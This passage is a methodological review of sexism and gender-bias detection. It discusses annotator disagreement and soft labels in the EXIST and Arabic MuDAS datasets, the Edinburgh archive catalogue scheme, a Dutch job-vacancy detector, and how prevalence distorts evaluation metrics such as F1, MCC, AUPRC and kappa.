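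The comparison is slightly confounded because the hard-label loss gave extra weight to the rarest class, which can raise macro F1 by itself, and could not use the 835 of 3,984 memes that had no hard label. Still, each loss did better on the measure it most resembles, so a team needs to know which measure matters before choosing a loss.

### Prevalence depends on the voters

The 348 English EXIST annotators in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* called 41.8% of their tweets sexist on average, but individual rates ranged from 10.5% to 93.0%. If every annotator had a 41.8% chance of calling a tweet sexist and read 57 randomly chosen tweets, nearly all the rates would fall between about 22% and 61%. Chance differences in which tweets each person read are therefore unlikely to explain the full range.

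The researchers sorted these annotators into three groups by how they labelled tweets. The first group, of 75 people, called about 22% of tweets sexist on average, the second, of 224, about 44%, and the third, of 49, about 64%. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and country did not predict which group someone was in. Similarly, Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues (2025) found in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark* that information about annotators' backgrounds did not improve their best detector.

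These results weaken the claim that majority votes silence a particular demographic group, but they don't refute it. The three groups reflect how often people answered "sexist" and how often they agreed with the majority. Women and men could answer "sexist" equally often and still disagree about which tweets are sexist.

The researchers also trained a separate detector for each group of annotators and found that this can exaggerate the differences between people. When the last stage of training used only tweets on which the groups disagreed, the detector for the group with the lowest rate of sexist labels labelled 1.5% of tweets sexist, while the group itself labelled 21.5%. The detector for the group with the highest rate labelled 95.3% sexist, while its annotators labelled 63.5%. Adding tweets on which the groups agreed moved the detectors' rates closer to the annotators', to 22.8% and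 55.0%.

Disagreements between annotators change the measured prevalence of sexism in a dataset. Suppose Ana, Bea and Cleo read the same 100 comments. Ana labels 15 as sexist, Bea labels 25, including all of Ana's, and Cleo labels 40, including all of Bea's. Dina, who could replace Ana, agrees with Cleo on every comment. If the majority label is used, replacing Ana with Dina raises the prevalence from 25% to 40%.

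| Votes needed to count as sexist | Ana, Bea and Cleo | Bea, Cleo and Dina |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 40% | 40% |
| At least two | 25% | 40% |
| All three | 15% | 25% |

Prevalence runs from 15% to 40%, although the comments are the same and nobody has changed their mind.

In real datasets, the share of texts labelled sexist depends on how many votes the label requires. In the English training tweets for EXIST 2023, 34.9% are sexist if the rule requires four of six votes, and 46.8% if three are enough. *What Majority Labels Hide* reports three votes on each of 6,731 Arabic comments. About 58% of the comments have at least one "sexist" vote, 42% have at least two and 24% have all three. A prevalence figure therefore means little unless the dataset's makers also give the voting rule and say who voted.

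### The Arabic sexism study

*What Majority Labels Hide*, published in November 2026, tests whether keeping annotators' individual votes produces a better detector. Its dataset, MuDAS, contains YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. The researchers chose 68 videos on subjects such as marriage, work and women's appearance, and used a language model for enriched sampling. Three native speakers, two men and one woman, labelled all the comments in each dialect.

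These annotators followed a written definition that broadened Kirk and colleagues'. It includes benevolent sexism (apparent praise or protection that confines women to traditional roles) and denial that women face discrimination. The three annotators agreed on 65.9% of comments and split on the other 34.1%, which are labelled contested in the study. One contested Saudi comment said that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children, and two of the three annotators called it sexist.

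The researchers trained two Arabic language models, MARBERT and AraBERT, in three ways: on the majority label, on the soft label, and with a separate output to predict each annotator's vote. They also gave GPT-5.6 Terra and four smaller Arabic-centred models the annotators' definition and correspondingly prompted them to give a verdict, estimate how many of the three annotators would say yes, or imitate one annotator from examples. They ran the imitation prompts only within single dialects. The combined test set had 1,347 comments.

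For MARBERT and AraBERT, the type of label made little difference to the final classifications. Their average macro F1 on the combined test set was 0.765 with majority labels and 0.774 with each of the other two methods. None of the 16 comparisons with majority-label training showed a clear difference.

The researchers also measured the Manhattan distance between the predictions and the votes. This is twice the gap between the predicted and actual shares of "sexist" votes, so 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst score. The average distance fell from 0.496 with majority labels to 0.462 with soft labels and 0.447 with separate outputs.

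That average combines gains on contested comments with losses on unanimous ones. Soft-label training brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of eight combinations of model and test set, but moved them further from the votes on unanimous comments in six. A detector that became less confident about everything would produce this pattern. Suppose it lowers its probability of "sexist" from 0.95 to 0.80 on two comments, one labelled sexist by two of three annotators and the other by all three. The distance from the votes falls from 0.57 to 0.27 on the first comment and rises from 0.10 to 0.40 on the second.

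The researchers tested whether the models had learned which comments divide people. They ranked comments by how close the predicted share was to a half and scored the ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen contested comment ranks above a randomly chosen unanimous one. Guessing scores 0.5. MARBERT and AraBERT scored between 0.58 and 0.67 across all three kinds of training, while a simple model based on word frequencies scored about 0.59 or 0.60. Soft labels improved on majority labels by at most 0.04. GPT-5.6 Terra was no better, at 0.54 to 0.62.

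The votes were more useful for interpreting errors. Scored against the majority label, MARBERT, AraBERT and GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments but only 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. An annotator picked at random from the three would also disagree with the majority on a third of contested comments, so the detectors' errors on these comments may be due as much to the label as to the detector.

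Errors are easier to interpret on comments where all three annotators agreed. GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged as sexist 35 comments of religious or modesty advice that both trained models, MARBERT and AraBERT, classified correctly. All three annotators had labelled 23 of these not sexist. One comment told a "sister" that Muslim women are obliged to wear the hijab. The trained models tended to miss sexist comments instead. Both missed 73 that GPT-5.6 Terra caught, including 35 that all three annotators had labelled sexist. The macro F1 scores, 0.759 for MARBERT, 0.771 for AraBERT and 0.799 for GPT-5.6 Terra, do not show this difference.

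### Careless votes, unclear rules and small panels

An obvious objection is that many split votes are just mistakes. The researchers behind MuDAS checked for this by hiding 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and every annotator got at least 95% of them right. Annotators also repeated their earlier answer on 93.4% of 96 comments that they saw twice. That is about what one would expect if each person slipped on 3% of comments. At that rate, three people who agreed about everything would still split on about 10% of comments by accident. The actual figure was 34%, so carelessness seems to explain only part of the disagreement. (This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that slips are random and independent.)

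The evidence for EXIST is weaker. Its organisers used attention checks and monitored how long people took, but one English annotator agreed with the majority on only 43.5% of tweets. That person may have had an unusual outlook or been clicking at random, and the votes alone aren't enough to tell which.

Unclear rules are probably a bigger problem for EXIST than carelessness. Annotators had to answer yes if a tweet was sexist, described sexism or criticised it. Two people could agree that a tweet complains about unequal pay and still disagree about whether that makes the answer yes. The organisers treat disagreement as a difference in perspective, but the annotators also had detailed guidelines, so a split vote could reflect different values or different readings of the instructions. Röttger and colleagues object to a similar mixture of personal judgement and prescribed rules.

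Researchers who keep every annotator's label still have to choose the annotators. In the first pilot for MuDAS, some participants' answers differed markedly from the others'. The researchers then restricted the task to people who were born in the relevant country, lived there and held its nationality. That is a reasonable way to define a community, but it removed some disagreement before the main labelling began.

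A more practical objection is that people who use these labels often face a binary choice. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and an employer has to publish an advertisement or rewrite it. Perspectivists can reply that soft labels let these people choose their own threshold. A platform might remove posts that five in six readers would call sexist and send those that divide readers to a human reviewer. But a new post has no annotations, so the platform must rely on the detector's estimate. With an AUROC of 0.67 at best, a detector would send reviewers many posts on which people agree and miss many on which they don't.

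Six votes also give only a very rough estimate of what readers in general think. After a 4 to 2 vote, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of similar readers who would call the tweet sexist runs from about 30% to 90%. A hard label is based on the same six votes and doesn't show the uncertainty. In training, errors in individual soft labels partly cancel out over thousands of texts. They cancel out less when the same six people read a whole batch of tweets, as in EXIST, because an unusual group shifts every label in its batch.

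Small panels also distort the scores. Suppose exactly half of all readers would call a comment sexist, and a detector correctly predicts 0.5. Its average Manhattan distance from the votes of six randomly chosen readers would still be 0.31. With three readers, as in the Arabic study, it would be 0.50. A poor soft score can therefore come from too few readers.

### Choosing between hard and soft labels

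Hard labels suit an organisation that enforces its own written policy. They also suit narrow questions with a checkable answer, such as whether a job advertisement uses "he" for an applicant of unknown sex.

Soft labels suit questions about readers, such as what share of an audience would object to a slogan or which kinds of remark divide people most. The annotators should then resemble the audience, and three or six per text are too few if the share for each text matters.

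Releasing the individual votes alongside the final labels lets a dataset's users apply their own voting rule or calculate soft labels, which they cannot do with only the majority answer.

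## The case for building a detector for one kind of document

Individual votes are of little use to an archivist if nobody asked the annotators about the kind of bias that archives contain. One entry in the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue says that Susan Binnie Anderson, a doctor who died in 1975, "found it difficult to keep her medical career going" as a young married woman with two small children. The entry insults nobody, so a detector trained on abusive Reddit comments would be unlikely to flag it. But a reader might notice that it presents marriage and motherhood as a sufficient explanation and doesn't mention whether her husband's career suffered too.

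Some researchers would build a separate detector for each kind of document, because bias takes different forms in each. In a catalogue it often lies in what the cataloguer left out, while in a job advertisement it may be a polite request for a saleswoman. These researchers think the categories, the annotators and the test texts should all come from the place where people will use the detector. Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020) give the theory behind this view in *Situated Data, Situated Systems*. They argue that all language records somebody's interpretation at a particular time and place, so researchers should define bias together with the people who write, manage and use the texts, and with the people the texts describe.

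### The Edinburgh archive scheme

Havens, Terras and colleagues interviewed archivists while drawing up codes for annotating gender bias in Edinburgh's own catalogue (*Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation*, 2022). The archivists said they found bias in missing information, because the catalogue gave less detail about women than about men. The team added a code for omission, and annotators used it more than any other code that depends on social context. The later version of the scheme has ten codes.

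| Code | What annotators mark | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | "He", "she" and other gendered pronouns | "He" in an entry about a surgeon |
| Gendered role | A word that gives a person's role and gender | "Ladies" in the title of a needlework map |
| Generalisation | A gender-specific term for a group that may include others | "Midwifery" in a list of medical classes |
| Feminine | A name that the entry links to feminine words | Yolanda Sonnabend, whom the entry calls "she" |
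| Masculine | A name that the entry links to masculine words | Martin Luther, "the man and his work" |
| Non-binary | A name that the entry links to non-binary words | An invented student whom the entry calls "they" |
| Unknown | A name with no gendered word attached | Niecks, in "Testimonials in favour of Niecks" |
| Occupation | A paid job title | "Surgeon" |
| Omission | Wording that leaves out someone's identity or contribution | "His mistress", in an entry that names the others in a portrait |
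| Stereotype | A reductive expectation of someone's behaviour or preferences | A wife who "took an active interest in her husband's work" |

Only the generalisation, omission and stereotype codes mark bias. The others record gendered language so that the archive can check, for example, whether "he" far outnumbers "she" across its collections. Annotators had to label a person's gender from words in the same description, not guess it from a first name or a job, so one person could be "feminine" in one description and "unknown" in the next. Annotators never used the non-binary code, which leaves nine codes in the data.

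The dataset has 11,888 descriptions, about a fifth of the catalogue's text. Those with a known date run from 1896 to 2020. Five women labelled the descriptions: Lucy Havens, who led the project, and four PhD students with experience in gender studies or archives. Two of the students coded names and wording, the other two coded occupations, omissions and stereotypes, and Havens used every code. For each group of codes, two people labelled most of the text and three labelled a tenth of it. The work took about 400 hours and cost £5,334.

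### Why the classifiers outscored the annotators' agreement

*Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* describes three kinds of classifier, which the team trained after merging the annotators' labels into a single set of 55,260 codes. The first marks pronouns, roles and generalisations, and the second marks names and job titles. The third classifies each whole description as containing an omission, a stereotype, both or neither. The team avoided pretrained language models because these could introduce biases from their training text.

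The researchers also chained the classifiers, feeding the output of the first two into the third, to see whether spotting a word such as "Mrs" helps a classifier recognise a stereotype. The scores below are averages for omission and stereotype.

| Comparison | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators against each other | 0.485 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Annotators against the merged labels | 0.996 | 0.662 | 0.786 |
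| Third classifier alone | 0.899 | 0.643 | 0.747 |
| With pronouns, roles and generalisations | 0.889 | 0.667 | 0.760 |
| With names and job titles | 0.888 | 0.669 | 0.761 |
| With both | 0.896 | 0.644 | 0.747 |

Chaining the classifiers raised F1 by at most 0.014, and the gain disappeared when the third classifier received both sets of codes, so the results are weak evidence that gendered words help.

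The more striking gap is between 0.427 for the annotators and about 0.75 for the classifiers. The two figures measure agreement with different things, so the gap doesn't show that the classifiers recognise bias better than people do. In *Towards Gender Biased Language Classification*, Havens (2022) explains that when she merged the annotators' labels for omission and stereotype, she kept every label that any annotator had applied, unless it was an obvious mistake.

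The omission counts show how this affects the scores. Havens and annotator 3, one of the students, read the same 485 files. They agreed on 1,376 omissions, while Havens marked another 3,259 alone and annotator 3 another 914, which gives an F1 of 0.40 between them.

Now combine all their labels, which gives a list of 5,549 omissions. Neither woman can have a false alarm on this list, because it includes everything she marked. Havens's precision is therefore 1 and her recall 84%, for an F1 of 0.91. Annotator 3 also has a precision of 1, with a recall of 41% and an F1 of 0.58. Their average has risen from 0.40 to 0.75, although neither has changed her mind about a single entry. (Their actual scores against the merged labels are very close to this, at 0.91 and 0.57.)

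The researchers train a classifier on the combined list and score it against the same list. Suppose it found 60% of the 5,549 omissions and raised 500 false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.71, far above the F1 of 0.40 between the two women, even though it missed 40% of the omissions they marked.

It is fairer to compare the classifiers with the annotators' score of 0.786 against the merged labels, which is slightly better overall. The best classifiers scored higher than the annotators on stereotypes (0.843 to 0.815) but lower on omissions (0.682 to 0.757). This comparison is still rough. The merged set is made up of the annotators' own labels, which almost guarantees them high precision, but each annotator loses recall whenever a colleague marks something extra. The units also seem to differ, since the annotators' scores compare marked passages while the classifier labels whole descriptions. To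 find out whether people or classifiers are more accurate, the team would need a new group of experts to label new descriptions.

Some of the disagreement was about incomplete names rather than gender. Annotator 3 noted that she did not count an incomplete name as an omission if the full name appeared elsewhere in the collection. Havens and annotator 4 counted it unless the full name appeared in the same description. A clearer rule could have settled this. Instead, keeping everyone's labels meant applying the broader definition, because Havens had also annotated annotator 3's files. Some of the omissions that the classifier finds may therefore be little more than surnames without first names.

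### What the heritage professionals disputed

Ten people who work with the university's heritage collections then joined a two-hour workshop. They discussed three labelled descriptions from the training data and later looked at counts of the codes the classifiers had assigned across whole collections, so the workshop was a better test of the scheme than of the classifiers' individual decisions.

Several participants feared that the codes marked words for removal. In old records, "Mrs" and a surname may be all that survives of a woman's identity. One participant said the word "Mrs" had helped to identify the wife in a portrait of a couple, and her money turned out to have paid for much of their art collection. The researchers replied that they wanted to make possible bias easier to find and did not plan to delete it.

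Participants also found gender bias in the codes. The occupation code covers only paid job titles, so annotators had not applied it to "housekeeping" or "coronation", although the latter hints at Elizabeth II's occupation. They had coded her name as "unknown" because nothing else in that description indicated her gender. One participant objected that this hid a woman in power.

The stereotype label caused the most debate. It applied to a description of a woman's collection of news cuttings, which mentioned housekeeping. One participant asked whether the mention of housekeeping was the reason for the label. Another thought the problem was that the cataloguer had summed up her reading as "general interests", where a man might have been called an avid researcher of the Second World War. A third said the label could be unfair to her if housekeeping had been her life's mission. A detector that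 outputs only "stereotype" would leave its users with the same disagreement.

Sometimes no wording satisfies everyone. One participant recalled a record in which someone called themselves a "Highland traveller". A present-day member of that community had asked the archive to replace the name with the current term. The group agreed that it was best to keep both terms and explain them, even if this made the entry clumsy.

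Participants had mixed views of the classifiers. One was not surprised to see many stereotype codes in the papers of Godfrey Thomson, whose early work she connected with eugenics, but she wanted to check that this was the reason. Another suspected that a fault in the data caused the high counts for a collection of slides, while a colleague attributed them to the collection's colonial material. Someone would have to read the flagged descriptions to settle either question. Participants mostly wanted the classifiers to pick out entries for a person to review, and one thought the results could support a request for more staff. Nobody commented on the chart of true and false positives.

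### Suspect words in Dutch vacancies

Detecting bias in job advertisements is a narrower task, because the law forbids some wording outright. Dutch authorities can search vacancies for terms on a "forbidden list", such as "male". But this search cannot distinguish an advertisement for a male prison guard from one for a guard who will work with male prisoners. In *Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models*, Vethman, Adhikari and colleagues (2022) trained detectors to make that distinction. They worked with the Dutch labour inspectorate, the employment insurance agency and the national human rights institute.

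The researchers first searched 2.4 million job vacancies from 2018 for suspect terms and read 100 sentences for each term. Some terms hardly needed context. "Without an accent", for example, was discriminatory every time. But "woman" was discriminatory in only 8% of sentences and "man" in 4%, so the team chose to work on gender, the harder problem.

Five officials from the inspectorate and the insurance agency then labelled 5,947 sentences, each containing a suspect term. They marked whether they "highly suspected" discrimination, because only a court can decide that it occurred. They did in 28.8% of sentences. The researchers trained seven detectors and compared them by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. BERT, the only one that represents each word in its context, scored 83.3%, compared with 76.8% for the best detector based on word counts.

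If the forbidden list picks out 1,000 such sentences, about 288 are suspect, and an inspector has to read all 1,000 to find them. With BERT set to catch 80% of the suspect sentences, three quarters of the sentences it flags are suspect. The inspector would then read about 307 sentences, find 230 suspect ones and miss 58.

The team also tested BERT on terms that it had not seen in training, by leaving out one term at a time.

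| Term (in translation) | Sentences | Suspected discrimination | Average precision when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1,059 | 60.7% | 0.93 |
| Male | 505 | 47.1% | 0.90 |
| Man, men | 997 | 25.6% | 0.64 |
| Woman, women | 993 | 20.0% | 0.53 |
| Lady, ladies | 985 | 18.1% | 0.67 |
| Boy, boys | 997 | 10.9% | 0.53 |

Random guessing would score roughly the percentage in the third column, so performance falls less steeply from "female" to "boy" than it appears to in the last column. BERT's 0.53 on "boy" is about five times what guessing would achieve.

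In a harder test, the researchers ran BERT on sentences with none of the listed terms and read the 100 that it rated most suspect. They judged 37 to be discriminatory, compared with seven for the next best detector. However, BERT's total falls to 12 without the sentences that contain job titles ending in "-man", such as "timmerman" (carpenter), which many Dutch speakers read as neutral.

The labels have weaknesses too. All five officials labelled the same 600 sentences, but each remaining sentence had only one labeller. Fleiss' kappa for the shared sentences was 0.557, which falls outside the paper's own confidence interval of 0.565 to 0.611, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The officials also suspected discrimination far more often than the researchers had in their first reading, where only 22% of sentences with "female" seemed discriminatory. That gap is too large for chance alone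 to explain, so either the officials were stricter or the two samples differed in some other way.

### Open gender requirements and EU law

The Dutch detector looks for a few discriminatory uses among many innocent ones. Employers in other job markets are much more open about wanting a man or a woman, as some advertisements in India show. *ArabJobs* (El-Haj, 2025) contains 8,546 Arabic advertisements from seven recruitment sites in Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. According to the sites' own gender labels, 72% of the advertisements targeted one gender, with 4,767 seeking men and 1,374 seeking women, while 2,405 were neutral.

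A detector adds little where an advertisement says "males only" or the site already records the employer's preference. Bias is harder to detect in the job descriptions, some of which ask for a woman who is "beautiful", unmarried or not veiled. El-Haj counts these requirements as bias, though they are separate from the gender label. A detector trained to predict that label would learn whether an employer wants a man or a woman, which is only part of what El-Haj means by bias. El-Haj presents the collection as a benchmark for gender bias detection but reports no detector's score on it.

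The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive requires all public and private employers, whatever their size, to use gender-neutral job advertisements and job titles, as the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains. Leaving out phrases like "males only" is no longer enough. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write this into national law, but most missed the deadline. Simpson and Dian-Hansell, in *The Transposition Deadline Has Passed And Most Member States Missed It*, counted four states that had met it: Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia. Three more had partly written the directive into law, ten had published a draft, and ten, including Germany, Spain and Sweden, had published nothing.

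Ogletree Deakins adds Greece to the states that have finished, and Estonia to those that have introduced only the recruitment rules. The Netherlands planned to finish by 1 January 2027, according to the consultancy Deloitte. For Belgium, a later Deloitte update lists rules for parts of the public sector but no duty on private employers.

The rule may matter even where national law is missing. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *EU Pay Transparency Directive*, considers it clear enough for people to rely on directly in national courts. (In general, EU law allows this against public employers but not private ones.)

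Whether "timmerman" is a gender-neutral job title is still a question for each language and legal system. National laws may not answer it, because the law firm Littler reports that states are copying the requirement almost word for word. An employer who wants to comply would need a detector with labels for job titles. The Dutch sentences could be a starting point, but the officials labelled them for suspected discrimination, so someone would have to relabel them under the new rule.

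### Small datasets and single institutions

These projects depend on very few people. One official's opinion decided most of the Dutch labels. Havens led the Edinburgh project, merged the labels and had herself applied 83% of the merged omission labels in the files she read. Any blind spot of hers could therefore affect both the training data and the test data. Outsiders can at least study the published scheme, which they can't do with a company's private data, such as the iShield.ai dataset.

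Supporters can answer that a narrow task needs fewer examples. In the Dutch study, BERT overtook the simpler word-count models with about 18% of the training data, or roughly 1,000 sentences. Both projects also used much weaker models than those available now. A current language model might apply the officials' definition with few or no examples. The officials could then spend most of their time labelling a test set, and several of them could read each sentence.

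The results are also hard to compare with those of other detectors. Edinburgh's 0.761 is a macro F1 for two kinds of bias in catalogue entries, and the Dutch 83.3% is an average precision for sentences that a word list had already selected, so neither shows how the detectors would rank beside the best EDOS system (macro F1 of 0.87). Supporters may reply that an inspector only needs to know whether a detector improves on current practice. The Dutch study measures this by comparing BERT with the forbidden list on the same kind of sentences. The Edinburgh study has no similar comparison with archivists' usual way of finding biased entries.

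Neither team ran a general-purpose detector on its own documents. The two projects make a good case for definitions that suit the setting, because a scheme for online abuse would have no code for a missing first name. They don't show that a detector trained in the setting finds bias better than a general one given the same definition.

Results from one institution may also not carry over to similar ones. The Edinburgh classifiers learned from word frequencies in a catalogue with many entries on Scottish religion, university teaching and town planning. They could have learned which collections tend to contain stereotypes, and the words that identify those collections may not appear in other catalogues. Job advertisements vary between countries too. In ArabJobs, 84% of advertisements from the United Arab Emirates targeted one gender, compared with 67% of those from Egypt.

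Havens and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They present Edinburgh as one case study and hope others will follow, so that researchers can see which parts of the method work elsewhere. The archive's immediate job is to review the other four fifths of the same catalogue, where the cataloguing habits are probably similar. Another archive might well want different codes.

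## How the share of biased texts changes a detector's score

The Dutch officials labelled only sentences with a suspect term, and EDOS came from enriched sampling, so biased text is almost certainly far more common in both datasets than in their sources as a whole. Because precision and F1 depend on prevalence, a detector with the same error rates on two collections can score well on one and badly on the other.

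### From error rates to precision

Call the prevalence p, the detector's recall r and its false positive rate f. Biased texts make up a share p of the collection and the detector flags a share r of them, so correct flags make up rp of all texts. Unbiased texts make up 1 − p and the detector flags a share f of those, so false alarms make up f(1 − p). Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

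precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The detector in the earlier example of 1,000 texts had a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. In the table below, both stay fixed and only the share of biased texts changes.

| Prevalence | Biased texts flagged, per 100,000 texts | Unbiased texts flagged, per 100,000 texts | Precision | F1, biased class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
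| 24% (as in EDOS) | 19,200 | 3,800 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 0.016 | 0.03 |

As the share of biased texts falls from 10% to 0.1%, the number of false alarms barely changes, while the number of correct flags falls a hundredfold. When 1% of texts are biased, about six in seven flags are wrong.

At the prevalence in EDOS, this detector's macro F1 would be 0.88, about level with the best system in the 2023 competition. For half its flags to be correct at 1% prevalence, its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.8% with no loss of recall. At 0.1% prevalence, the rate would have to fall to 0.08%.

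The calculation assumes that r and f stay the same when the prevalence changes. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through a case with the same error rates and warn that this assumption rarely holds in real data. For sexism, the error could go in either direction. Many of the non-sexist entries in EDOS come from hostile forums and contain sexist keywords, so ordinary posts might cause fewer false alarms. But the sexism that keywords and older classifiers find may also be easier to detect, in which case recall would fall on a random sample.

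### What accuracy, F1 and MCC show at low prevalence

The next table scores the same detector in five ways. The last column is for a detector that never flags anything.

| Score | 24% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence | Flags nothing, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.914 | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.990 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.913 | 0.966 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Macro F1 | 0.880 | 0.605 | 0.503 | 0.497 |
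| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.761 | 0.321 | 0.108 | undefined |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |

Accuracy and weighted F1 rise as the detector's flags become less reliable, because both depend mostly on the unbiased texts. At 1% prevalence, the detector scores lower on both than one that never flags a text. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) found no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy and showed that weighted F1 can rise when a classifier makes an extra mistake.

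Macro F1 falls as biased texts become rarer, but it understates how unreliable the detector's flags become. The 0.61 at 1% prevalence is the average of 0.24 on biased texts and 0.97 on unbiased ones. A detector that flags nothing would still score about 0.5 at that prevalence, because its F1 would be 0 on biased texts and almost 1 on unbiased ones. The 0.61 is therefore a small improvement on that baseline, but it will look fairly good to a reader who assumes the baseline is zero.

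Macro F1 is also calculated in more than one way. The version in this table averages the F1 scores of the two classes. Opitz notes that some papers instead average precision and recall over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the same detector at 1% prevalence, this second version gives 0.69. One team in a 2023 competition trained its system with the usual formula and later learned that the organisers had used the other one. Opitz read 42 overview papers from SemEval, the series of competitions that EDOS belonged to, and found that fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. Nearly three quarters gave no reason for choosing their metric, or only a stock phrase.

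The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the gold labels and the detector's answers. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 on average for guessing. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms, FN for missed biased texts and TN for unbiased texts that the detector passes, the formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TN + FN)(TP + FN)(TN + FP))

In 10,000 texts at 1% prevalence, the detector produces 80 true positives, 495 false positives, 20 false negatives and 9,405 true negatives, which gives an MCC of 0.32. Unlike accuracy, MCC shows the drop in quality. But a low MCC can come from either a poor detector or a rare class, so comparing scores across test sets with different prevalences doesn't show which detector is better. Some papers, such as *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (Hermary, Mejri and Aouada,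 2026), rescale MCC to run from 0 to 1, so that 0.32 becomes 0.66 and guessing scores 0.5.

Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on each class, stays at 0.875 whatever the prevalence, so it suits comparisons between collections. But it doesn't show whether 6% of the flags are wrong or 98%. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes the same problem in software that looks for early cancer, where a low false positive rate can still produce an unmanageable number of false alarms.

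Opitz's most useful suggestion for this problem is to report recall for each class. Recall on unbiased texts is 1 − f, so a reader who has both recall figures and an estimate of prevalence can calculate precision with the formula above.

The choice of metric probably matters less on a dataset like EDOS than on a random sample of posts. Hermary and colleagues calculated F1, MCC and two ranking scores across the whole range of possible error rates. The four scores rose and fell together when between 10% and 28% of cases were positive, but diverged when the share was below about 6%. One detector could therefore outscore another on every metric on EDOS, but on only some of them on a random sample of posts.

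Most detectors give each text a score and flag those above a cut-off, and the best cut-off also changes with the share of biased texts. In *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, a 2025 study of rare events, the cut-off that gave the highest F1 rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 in one setting as positives fell from one in a hundred to one in a million. The best cut-off for MCC rose by almost the same amount. A team that tunes its cut-off on a sample enriched with biased texts will probably flag far too many posts in ordinary data.

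### AUROC, AUPRC and a popular mistake

AUROC and AUPRC measure how well a detector ranks texts, without requiring a choice of threshold. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. It equals the chance that a random biased text scores higher than a random unbiased one. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Researchers often calculate it as average precision, the score used in the Dutch vacancy study.

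Baygin and colleagues show that prevalence affects average precision but not AUROC. They took 100 positive and 100 negative scores, then repeated each negative 99 times to lower the prevalence from 50% to 1%. The ranking did not change and AUROC stayed at 0.866, but average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.51 at 50% prevalence and 0.01 at 1%. Similarly, BERT's score of 83.3% on Dutch sentences applies only where about 29% of sentences are suspect.

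Many papers advise researchers to prefer AUPRC when one class is rare. *VAE-Inf* (2026) gives the usual reason, that the common class can dominate AUROC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is wrong and prove a result showing how the two scores differ.

Take the score of each biased text in turn as the threshold t, and find the false positive rate at that threshold, f(t). Then average over all the biased texts:

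AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of [f(t) / share of all texts scoring above t]

The only difference that depends on the detector is the division in the second formula. Few texts score above t near the top of the ranking, so with the division, a false alarm there lowers the score more than one further down. AUROC counts every wrongly ordered pair equally.

A ranking of ten texts illustrates this. Two are biased, and the detector puts them in second and sixth place.

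| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Biased texts in places 2 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Biased texts in places 1 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Biased texts in places 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Moving either biased text up one place raises AUROC by the same amount, but moving the one at the top raises average precision about eight times as much as moving the one further down. Which metric is better depends on what the detector is for, not on class imbalance. A moderator who reads only the highest-scoring posts should care most about mistakes at the top of the list, so average precision is the better guide. An inspector who must not miss discriminatory advertisements will set a low threshold, so mistakes further down matter more and AUROC is better. McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUROC when it isn't yet known how the detector will be used.

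They also warn that if positives are much rarer in one group than in another, the correction that raises AUPRC most will tend to be in the group where positives are more common. Their proof assumes that the detector's probabilities are accurate for the group where positives are rarer. In a simulation where 5% of one group and 1% of the other were positive, choosing changes by AUPRC improved the ranking for the first group and, in the more realistic version, made it worse for the second. The effect was milder on real data, where the groups' rates were closer, and results were mixed for some datasets. Someone who uses AUPRC to tune a single sexism detector for several forums could still end up improving it mainly for the forum where sexism is most common.

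McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that recommended AUPRC for imbalanced classes, of which 167 cited nothing in support and another 135 cited only papers that don't contain the claim. They object to using AUPRC to choose between detectors, but it still reasonably describes how one detector would do on a particular stream of text, as long as biased texts are as common in the test set as in the stream.

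### Low kappa with high agreement

Prevalence also affects measures of agreement between annotators. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 texts and each marks 30 as biased, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on those 10 and on the 950 that neither marked, or 96% of texts. Two people who each marked 3% at random would agree on 0.03² + 0.97², or 94.2%. Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.960 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or 0.31. If each annotator had marked half the texts, the same 96% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.92.

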